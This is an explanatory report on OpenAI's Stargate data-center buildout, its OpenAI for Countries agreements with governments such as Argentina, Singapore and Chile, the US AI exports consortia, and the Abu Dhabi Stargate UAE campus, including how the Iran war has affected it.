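# OpenAI's Stargate and its infrastructure deals with governments

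## What was announced at the White House in January 2025, and what has been built?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announces very large data centers under the name Stargate. Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan for the United States, which President Donald Trump presented at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the software and cloud company Oracle. In May 2025 OpenAI started offering similar projects to other governments, beginning with one in Abu Dhabi. The deals give OpenAI computing power and are also a form of infrastructure diplomacy, the use of data-center deals to build relations between a company, its home government and other states.

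### Compute and gigawatts

An AI company needs compute, the processing power of specialized chips, both to train a model and to run it. Training takes many thousands of chips working together, and every answer the finished model gives takes more chip time. OpenAI argued in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that more compute makes better models, which bring in more users, whose payments fund more compute. A company raising money to build would naturally argue this, but the reasoning does explain why OpenAI's targets keep rising.

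The industry measures data centers by electrical power because chips change too fast to be a good unit of size. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 750,000 American homes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, permits and company filings.

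These power figures aren't always comparable, because some cover only the computing hardware ("IT power") and others include cooling and everything else on the site. Epoch AI usually estimates the total at 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power. Companies have mixed the two when describing Stargate sites. Gigawatts also don't measure computing capacity directly, since newer chips do more with the same electricity.

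### The announcement of January 21, 2025

On his first full day back in office, Trump stood in the Roosevelt Room with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*). The companies' joint statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025), described "a new company" that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". OpenAI and SoftBank promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs, while Oracle gave a figure of 100,000 (Nolan, 2025).

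The statement gave no figure in gigawatts. OpenAI has since described its January 2025 commitment as 10 GW by 2029, and it now reports progress against that target. The change is convenient because a company can meet a target for "securing" gigawatts by signing contracts, whereas $100 billion deployed immediately would have to show up as spending.

SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company, were to provide the first equity. The partners did not disclose how much each would contribute. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. Oracle and OpenAI were also named as technology partners, along with Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia, which were not listed as funders. The partners said they were still finalizing "definitive agreements", so Trump presented an intention to invest, not a closed deal.

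The funding was to be private, and the government's role at the announcement was political. Trump attended and said he would use emergency declarations to get AI infrastructure built, and Nolan reported that observers expected executive orders on energy supply. By September 2025 the project was known as a "public–private partnership" meant to push construction past regulatory hurdles, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). That description overstates the government's role, since the January statement mentioned no federal funds.

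The federal government later made a more tangible contribution by providing land. The Department of Energy listed 16 federal sites where it could invite companies to build data centers. One of them, Newsday reported, was a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has since taken a lease.

### Did the money exist?

Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, publicly dismissed the plan, saying, "They don't actually have the money." Edwards (2025) recalled the remark six months later in *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas*. Altman replied on X, which Musk owns, that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site, in Texas, where work had already begun.

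Both men were partly right. Land clearing at Abilene, Texas, began at the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The new company therefore had not started the work, and it did very little afterwards. In early 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that the joint venture had no dedicated team and no facilities under development, and that the partners were deadlocked over leadership, structure and who would pay, according to Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in practice abandoned the joint venture in favor of separate deals with Oracle and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI now called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

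In January 2025, "Stargate" was the name of a company with four funders and a chairman. By April 2026, it had become a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). A site with Stargate in its name may therefore not have received any money from the venture that Trump announced. MGX, for example, is not the developer or the chip owner at any of the American sites described below.

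Musk's remark therefore fits the joint venture fairly well, but it failed as a prediction that nothing would get built, because other companies found the money. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed on 4.5 GW of additional capacity, part of a deal reportedly worth $30 billion a year, as Edwards noted. In September the partners named five more sites. Oracle was to finance three of them and oversee their construction, according to a New York Times report cited by SiliconANGLE (2025).

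The New Mexico campus shows how such an arrangement works. The developers STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets put up the buildings. According to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, Oracle leases them for 18 years and OpenAI is the final customer. Pitcock (2026), writing on Oracle's behalf in *Oracle advances American AI innovation in New Mexico*, confirmed that Oracle is the tenant. Oracle also owns the chips. OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the hardware, but it has promised to pay for their use over many years, and everyone else's investment depends on that promise.

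### Abilene

Abilene is the one American Stargate site known to be running. The infrastructure company Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI dates its eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power, as follows:

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW |
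| November 2026 | 8 (estimate) | 824 MW |

The September 2026 figure is the most reliable. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to the customer. It gave no date for the last two, and Epoch AI inferred their completion from the pace of the earlier ones. Such inferences can be premature. In April 2026 Epoch AI first put the site's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of total facility power because it believed four buildings were running. Oracle then disclosed that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 GW on April 23.

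Even with that uncertainty, Abilene is a very large data center. At 824 MW, it would rank third among those Epoch AI tracks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion, a little under a third of the sum the partners planned to deploy immediately, but this excludes anything they and others have spent on unfinished sites.

### The other sites

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed seven American sites in April and found construction activity at all of them. Together they should exceed 9 GW of total facility power by 2029. Epoch AI has more recent pages on four of the six sites that were still unfinished. Shackelford County, Milam County and Port Washington had no computing power online in July (*OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*), and the New Mexico campus was still under construction in mid-2026 (*OpenAI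 Stargate New Mexico*).

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned total power | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026, the rest probably running by November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | Nothing online in July 2026; first building expected in August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK, BorderPlex | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction in mid-2026 |
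| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | Nothing online in July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Nothing online in July 2026; two buildings half roofed |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Some land clear in April 2026 |

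Epoch AI expects most of these campuses to reach full size only in late 2028. Power supply can delay them as much as construction can. The Shackelford campus needs its own gas plant, but its supplier's first permit covered less than half of the campus's demand. Texas issued a new permit on November 19, 2026, for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*).

OpenAI also dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW. According to The Information, it declined the extra capacity early in 2026 and chose to place it elsewhere. Microsoft then joined Crusoe in a 900 MW project on the adjacent land. The change did not visibly harm the buildings already under construction, but it shows that a plan can fall through even with a named site and a developer ready to build.

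### Contracts against capacity

OpenAI's progress reports count planned or contracted capacity rather than running chips. In January 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Stargate Community* that it was "well beyond halfway" to 10 GW in planned capacity. Two buildings at Abilene were then operating, with 206 MW of IT power. On April 29, OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW, years early. Bloomberg Law specified that these were signed contracts, and The Decoder added that 2 GW of them came from Amazon, which had no part in the original venture.

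In July OpenAI expanded its plans again, announcing a 3.2 GW campus in Georgia. The headline of Collins (2026), *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, gives the price. Abilene cost about that much with far less power, so the Georgia figure probably excludes the chips.

The largest commitment came on August 17, when OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT power at the former uranium plant in Pike County, nearly ten times the size of Abilene. The announcement did not use the name Stargate. SB Energy, SoftBank's data center and energy company, will build, own and operate the campus, partly on land that the Department of Energy controls. The first 800 MW should be available in 2028 and construction should run through 2032, provided that permits, environmental reviews and financing come through. Estimates of the full cost go as high as $500 billion, as much as the entire plan of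 January 2025. Nelson repeated that figure from the New York Times in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development*.

Its financing renews the earlier doubt about money, because OpenAI will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available and expects to pay out of revenue and new investment. Nvidia, which will sell the chips and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, is in effect guaranteeing its own customer for the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI gives up the lease and no other tenant appears, Nvidia will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold. Deutscher (2026) reports these terms in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, citing the Wall Street Journal. A source in the Financial Times account had earlier explained a preference for Microsoft over OpenAI as a tenant by saying "they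 are more creditworthy."

Georgia, Pike County and the seven earlier sites add up to more than 20 GW announced, though the site figures don't all measure the same thing. That compares with at most 1.2 GW of total power in operation at Abilene by late 2026.

### What OpenAI gained politically

At the White House event, the president endorsed OpenAI's need for compute as a national interest, and the partners spoke in their statement of protecting "the national security of America and its allies". This support did not depend on construction schedules, and the relationship has lasted. When OpenAI signed in Pike County nineteen months later, it publicly thanked the Trump administration for helping to redevelop the federal site.

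A president's endorsement carries less weight with the people who live near the sites. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan campus has met local opposition. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that backed curbs on data center construction, and the governor-elect of Texas, which has three of the seven sites, had promised to pause permits. Two days after the election, OpenAI published pledges to host communities, described in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). The company promised to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers require, cut their power draw when demand peaks, and stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements.

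The event mattered more abroad because it gave other governments a model they could copy. In this model, a head of government backs the project, private partners raise most of the money, and OpenAI gets the capacity and puts its brand on the site. OpenAI began offering the model to other countries in May 2025, four months before the first building at Abilene began operating.

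## What does OpenAI for Countries offer, and what have governments signed?

OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries on May 7, 2025, saying that many governments wanted "their own Stargates". The program is part of the Stargate project, and its first goal was ten projects with individual countries or regions (OpenAI, 2025). Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said there would be no standard deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*. The published terms are best read as a list from which each government negotiates.

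### The terms of the offer

OpenAI would help build **data centers** in the partner country. The company didn't say who would pay, but Axios reported that participating countries would help fund the infrastructure. The partner would get construction work, a local industry and a way to keep sensitive data within its borders, while OpenAI would get computing capacity near new users without raising all the money itself.

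Citizens would get **a localized ChatGPT**, adapted to their language and culture, mainly to improve healthcare, education and public services. OpenAI named no price, but it would gain users and probably, later, paying customers. Deciding how far to adapt the model is difficult because a government may ask for changes that its own citizens wouldn't want. OpenAI published its principles for localization in February 2026, nine months after it made the offer.

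**Security controls.** OpenAI promised to keep investing in security, including the physical security of data centers. This helps protect the partner's data and OpenAI's most valuable property, its model weights. These are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

OpenAI and local investors would both put capital into a **national start-up fund**, in proportions OpenAI didn't specify. The government hopes the fund will create jobs and a domestic AI industry, and OpenAI can expect many of the start-ups to build on its models.

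**Investment in Stargate.** Partner countries would also "invest in expanding the global Stargate Project". That wording doesn't restrict the money to American sites, but the only campus OpenAI could cite at the time was in Texas, and it tied the investment to "continued US-led AI leadership". Abu Dhabi's MGX had set a precedent in January by becoming one of Stargate's first funders. Of all the terms, this one has the least obvious benefit for the partner, because OpenAI mentioned neither a share of profits nor reserved computing capacity in return.

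OpenAI would do all of this "in coordination with the US government", which has a say over where the technology goes through its export controls. A partner country therefore has to satisfy both OpenAI and Washington. The arrangement gives Washington influence over foreign projects without paying for them, and it gives OpenAI official support abroad.

### The argument for "democratic AI"

OpenAI uses "democratic AI" to mean AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, such as people's freedom to choose how they work with and direct AI, limits on governments using AI to "amass control", and a free market. Altman had set out the idea in a 2024 Washington Post article. Lehane used it to argue for infrastructure diplomacy, telling Axios that "the world's going to have to choose between democratic AI and autocratic" AI, and that there was a limited window to influence the choice. Autocratic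 AI here means China's. If the choice is unavoidable, a country that builds with OpenAI gets the freer system and Washington gains ground on its main rival.

The argument also suits OpenAI commercially. Axios pointed out that the company needs to expand globally for its enormous investments to pay off, and that people in the United States and abroad disagree about what democratic AI means. The argument's weakest premise is that governments have only two choices. A government can run Chinese models on American chips, fund its own developers, or use different countries' systems for different jobs. An American model also doesn't guarantee the freedoms on OpenAI's list, which depend largely on what the government using it does.

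OpenAI needed a different pitch for Europe, where most governments are already democratic and allied with Washington. In the foreword to OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (June 2025), Lehane wrote that the United States and Europe had together built the world's "financial rails" and should now do the same for AI. He urged the European Commission and member states to be ambitious about the "gigafactories", the very large AI computing sites that the EU plans, and called for a new transatlantic approach to regulating technology. The foreword gives European governments a reason to side with OpenAI, but the proposals that follow are all for the United States and offer Europe no new terms. They include faster permits for energy projects and a reserve of compute under long-term contract, which OpenAI thought would reassure investors about putting "hundreds of billions of dollars in foreign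 capital" into American infrastructure.

In August 2025 OpenAI released models whose weights anyone can download, and it adapted the argument again. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) presented the models as an incentive for "swing states", meaning countries that might choose either American or Chinese AI. A government could run the models on its own hardware and keep its data in the country. The statement was also aimed at Washington, where the White House had just endorsed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan. OpenAI called AI models "a form of soft power" and described building on American ones as a bet on American innovation and values. By then the company was using "democratic" and "US-led" almost interchangeably.

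### What governments have signed

OpenAI's agreements with governments outside the UAE differ in subject and legal form. A memorandum of understanding, which is usually non-binding, can cover a data center or a school program.

| Country | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Data center | Letter of intent |
| South Korea | Data centers, alongside memory-chip supply | Memorandum to evaluate opportunities |
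| Greece | ChatGPT in schools, credits for start-ups | Memorandum |
| Malta | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Agreement to use a product |
| Singapore | AI lab, training, wider access to AI | Memorandum with a spending commitment by OpenAI |
| Chile | AI in public offices, training, start-up support | Non-binding memorandum |

Argentina has the largest headline figure. President Javier Milei's government announced Stargate Argentina in October 2025 as a $25 billion project in Patagonia, and OpenAI presented it as a step toward making the country an AI hub for Latin America. OpenAI signed only a letter of intent and will put in no money upfront, according to New Energy Events' *OpenAI signs letter of intent for data center in Patagonia*. Sur Energy leads the project under an Argentine incentive scheme for large investments, and OpenAI would be the main buyer of computing capacity. As in New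 Mexico, other companies would build the site because they expect OpenAI to use it, but in Argentina OpenAI has so far stated only an intention to buy.

In South Korea, Samsung and SK hynix plan to make more of the advanced memory chips that OpenAI needs for AI hardware, with a target of 900,000 wafer starts a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips). The accompanying memorandum with the science ministry commits the two sides only to "evaluate opportunities" for data centers, in OpenAI's words.

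OpenAI has also announced sites in Norway and the United Kingdom, but neither announcement is evidence of a working data center. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who now heads OpenAI's work with countries, has courted Canada for more data centers, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026).

Agreements to use OpenAI's products are smaller and easier to carry out. Greece became one of the first countries to adopt ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, and its start-ups in fields such as health and climate get access to OpenAI's technology and credits to use it, according to Reuters' *Greece, OpenAI agree deal to boost innovation in schools, small businesses* (2025). In May 2026, Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, normally a paid subscription.

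In the Singapore partnership, which OpenAI (2026) announced on May 19, the company is the investor, reversing the direction of payment in its original offer. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information put OpenAI's commitment at more than S$300 million, though that figure doesn't show how much has been spent. The plan centers on an Applied AI Lab. A wealthy state with an established technology industry can evidently get OpenAI to pay for access to it.

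### Chile

Chile's agreement, signed on November 17, 2026, shows how little a country needs to promise to join the program. Science minister Ximena Lincolao signed the memorandum at a conference in California. According to Constantin, the two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork and training civil servants to use it safely. Start-ups could get technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and draft a first work plan, and the parties will decide later what each provides. OpenAI said the memorandum "sets no investment or purchasing commitment". The announced plans don't include data centers, a national version of ChatGPT or investment in Stargate.

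Chile's agreement works like a free trial. The first stage costs Chile nothing, but public bodies will have to pay if they decide to develop specific projects, according to El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026). By then OpenAI will have trained some of the officials who choose what to buy and will know the ministry's needs better than a competitor would. Chile isn't bound to OpenAI, and Minister Lincolao announced another AI agreement in the same week.

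Although the memorandum is modest, Chile's comptroller's office, which audits the legality of government acts, asked the ministry for records of it. Lincolao responded that Chile wanted to play in the big leagues of global innovation, according to CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026). She also said that the agreement involves no exchange of data, according to Puranoticia's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026). That may be true of the memorandum, but later projects could still involve data exchange because nobody has written their terms yet.

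### The American AI Exports Program

OpenAI said that the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner", supports the Chile partnership. The program was formerly called the American AI Exports Program, and SI stands for "Super Intelligence". It carries out Trump's executive order telling Commerce to promote American AI abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on AI made by adversaries.

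The program works through consortia, groups of companies that together offer everything a foreign buyer needs. Commerce set the rules in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package must cover five layers:

- hardware, including chips, data center equipment and cloud services
- data pipelines and labeling
- AI models
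- security
- applications for particular uses, such as education or healthcare

Each consortium has one "anchor member", an American company that submits the proposal and deals with the government on the group's behalf. OpenAI's phrase "anchor partner" presumably refers to this role, which would mean that OpenAI leads one of the packages. A company that mainly makes models would still need hardware partners, because the largest supplier in each layer has to belong to the consortium.

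Companies had submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16 Commerce named the first 33 consortia, and OpenAI signed with Chile the next day. American commercial diplomats will now offer the packages to foreign buyers from what officials call a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). When a buyer picks one, the consortium can get faster review of its export licenses, priority referrals for federal financing and help from American officials in dealing with the foreign government. Commerce does not guarantee that a designated consortium will get a license, a loan or a customer.

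In June 2026, before Commerce had chosen anyone, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The government says coordination wins markets that companies might lose on their own. According to the International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible for the program, said it would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values".

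Commerce's rules partly address the criticism. They favor proposals for markets where American engagement could affect whether a buyer chooses American technology or that of a "country of concern". But Commerce may also designate a package for any other market if it finds this in the national interest, and it set no limit on how many proposals it can select. The second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, looks more open to the criticism. According to the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, it covers consortia that companies form "in direct response to a specific, identified export opportunity". These companies find the opportunity before they ask for help, so the government would have to show that its support made the sale possible, quicker or safer.

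By this test, Chile's agreement is weak evidence that the program helps. OpenAI had signed comparable memoranda with Greece and Singapore before Commerce designated any consortium, so it could probably have signed this one without the program. The program may matter more if Chile later wants to buy hardware that needs an export license or federal financing.

### The UAE as first partner

The UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, was the first country to join OpenAI for Countries. Its national security adviser controls G42, the company that leads the data center campus there. This is in tension with OpenAI's claim that the program will prevent governments from using AI to amass control.

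Drawing on its remarks about swing states, OpenAI could reply that if the purpose is to keep undecided governments from building on Chinese AI, a program open only to democracies would miss many of the countries that matter most. This is a reasonable defense of the program as competition with China, but a much weaker defense of the claim about democracy, because a government can buy American technology and still use it to watch its citizens.

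To defend that claim, OpenAI would need conditions on use and a way to enforce them. The May 2025 announcement contained no political test for partners and no penalty for misuse. Asked about the line on amassing control, Lehane told Axios, "We do want to make sure we're protecting individual freedoms", which states an aim but not how OpenAI would enforce it. OpenAI has some leverage where it runs the service itself, since it can refuse requests or cut off a customer. It gives up that leverage with the open-weight models it offered swing states as an incentive, because a government can run them on its own machines, where OpenAI can't monitor their use.

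### Dependence on a company and a government

A country that runs its schools and public offices on ChatGPT depends on US policy as well as on OpenAI's prices and decisions. In June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, took its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a Trump administration directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Then, on June 26, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Officials feared that hackers could misuse such capable models.

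OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" and expected to widen access within weeks. Three weeks later, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating who could use the companies' frontier models, including those in OpenAI's Daybreak program. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

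Neither restriction was directed at OpenAI for Countries, so the effect on its partners has to be inferred, though the inference is fairly direct. If Washington can decide which customers get a new model, it can keep that model from a partner government, and OpenAI may be unable to prevent this even when it disagrees. A data center in the partner's country wouldn't help, because hosting one doesn't give the partner a right to the latest model.

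OpenAI's best reply is its open-weight models. Once a government has downloaded the weights, nobody can withdraw them remotely, and its data can stay under local control. But this doesn't give the country access to the newest closed models, and it still needs chips to run the open ones. In November 2026, six months after Singapore signed with OpenAI, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a license requirement on advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries. It exempted companies with American headquarters that meet reporting rules, so an American company can get such chips in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can.

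Lehane's argument implies this dependence, because if every country has to choose between American and Chinese AI, each will depend on one or the other. OpenAI claims that the American kind is safer. The company goes further when it talks about soft power, presenting foreign reliance on American models to Washington as an advantage. A partner government has reason to see the same reliance as a risk, and to ask for guarantees of continued access that OpenAI can't give without Washington's agreement.

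## How was Stargate UAE arranged, and how far has it got?

On May 15, 2025, the American and Emirati governments unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus, which is supposed to reach 5 GW. On May 22, OpenAI and five other companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster inside that campus. Only the first 200 MW, 4% of the campus's planned capacity, has a deadline, which is 2026.

### The governments' campus

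Trump attended the unveiling with the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, during a visit to Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the 10-square-mile campus and run it with several American companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The department described the unveiling as "breaking ground" on the first 1 GW, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the start of land clearing to June 9, more than three weeks later.

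Although the UAE would host the campus, the US Commerce Department said the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft). These companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 2,000 miles of Abu Dhabi, and the two governments would work together to check who the companies' customers were.

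Larry Ellison of Oracle has put more emphasis on local users. He said Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if Emirati institutions are customers of the American companies and don't control the capacity.

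### The companies' agreement

OpenAI said it developed the agreement "in close coordination with the U.S. government", and thanked Trump for making it possible. Altman also thanked Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, calling him "a dear personal friend" in a post quoted by The National (2025). Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, and he controls G42, OpenAI's business partner.

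The six partners have different jobs:

| Partner | Role |
|---|---|
| G42 | Leads and builds the project; probably owns the chips |
| OpenAI | Uses the computing power; operates the cluster with Oracle |
| Oracle | Operates the cluster with OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Supplies the AI chips |
| Cisco | Supplies networking, security and monitoring |
| SoftBank | Partner with no specified task |

Epoch AI judges that G42 is the likely owner of the chips, and IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* describes Cisco's work. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI will use another company's chips, as it does in Abilene, but the owner in Abu Dhabi answers to a senior official of a foreign government.

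In return, the UAE was to make a matching investment in Stargate's American data centers, but OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave no amount, deadline or site for it. The $1.4 trillion that OpenAI mentioned is the UAE's earlier and much broader pledge to invest in the United States. None of the seven American sites described above has an Emirati developer or chip owner, so any Emirati money that has arrived came as financing, which is harder to trace than development or ownership.

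News outlets widely misreported what the deal would do for ChatGPT users. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025), for example, reported that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus subscriptions "for its entire population". OpenAI had promised only that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", giving people "the ability to access OpenAI's technology". It didn't mention Plus or a price. It's hard to tell what the promise added, since people in the UAE could already use ChatGPT. Malta's agreement a year later did include free ChatGPT Plus for citizens.

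### How many chips would fit?

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that 5 GW could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including overheads such as cooling. At that rate, Stargate UAE's 1 GW would support about 500,000 chips, and its first 200 MW about 100,000.

Other assumptions give fewer chips. In Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assumed that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors would fill a 100 MW data center. At that rate, almost 2.9 kW per chip, the first 200 MW would hold only 70,000. The B200 is also a Blackwell chip, so the estimates probably differ because of the exact model and the allowance for overheads.

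Chip counts are also a poor guide to computing capacity several years ahead. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to match the computing capacity of 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, and the full 1 GW to match that of about 2 million. That is about eight times the capacity for five times the power, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips.

For the first year, chip supply looked like a tighter limit than electricity. Reported export terms would have let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, according to Epoch AI. At 2 kW per chip, filling the first phase at that rate would take one year, Stargate UAE five years and the whole campus 25. A July 2026 rule lifted the American restrictions, so power is now a more serious constraint. At full capacity, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power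 advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### The Iran war

The Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe places to invest, but in February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, and by then Iranian missiles had hit its Bahrain sites again.

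In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location wasn't public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, citing six people familiar with the matter. Four of them said the project would now likely become a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials were considering building some of it underground and putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Two people expected the first phase to go ahead at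 its existing site, with some added protection against air attacks.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" in the UAE's plans. In The Straits Times' account, neither company denied that later phases might move. Reuters couldn't establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

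Spreading the campus across several sites would limit the damage from any one strike, but it would also break up the huge concentration of chips that was planned. This matters most for training, since answering users' questions is easier to divide among sites. The Commerce Department emphasized answering questions in May 2025, so a dispersed campus could still do most of what the governments advertised. Each new site would need its own power connection and defenses, however.

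### What the war does to returns

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also estimated how the war affects the business case, using three assumptions that they considered relatively conservative:

- construction takes six months longer
- shipping disruption raises construction costs, excluding computing equipment, by 10%
- war insurance costs 0.5% of capital expenditure a year

They concluded that, under these assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn lower returns than one in the United States. It could still be profitable, but an American company would have one less financial reason to choose Abu Dhabi.

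Before the war, connecting a 100 MW data center took an average of about 22 months in the UAE, against two years in the United States, according to Just Security. A six-month delay turns that two-month lead into a four-month lag. Insurance looks like a smaller problem, since 0.5% of the $37.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the full 1 GW is about $190 million a year.

Epoch AI's cost estimate probably doesn't account for the war, because it comes to about $38 million per megawatt, the same as its figure for Abilene. Reuters put the cost of Stargate UAE lower, at $30 billion. The three authors' assumptions don't include a separate charge for underground construction or air defenses, which could reduce returns further if the companies have to pay for them. The Emirati government may well pay for some of this. It wants the campus as part of its move away from oil, so it has reasons to accept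 a lower return than a private investor would.

### Is the first 200 MW running?

As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that any part of Stargate UAE was running. Epoch AI's page, updated on November 23, listed the site as under construction, with 0 MW of current IT power.

| Part of the campus | Power | Chips at 2 kW each | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | 100,000 | Two buildings under construction, due by the end of 2026 |
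| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 MW | 400,000 | No clear sign of construction in November 2025 |
| Rest of the campus | 4 GW | 2 million | Planned, probably at several sites |

The deadline has slipped a little. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, published on a promotional site, gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase should be operating before the end of the year. On November 17, a press release carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year".

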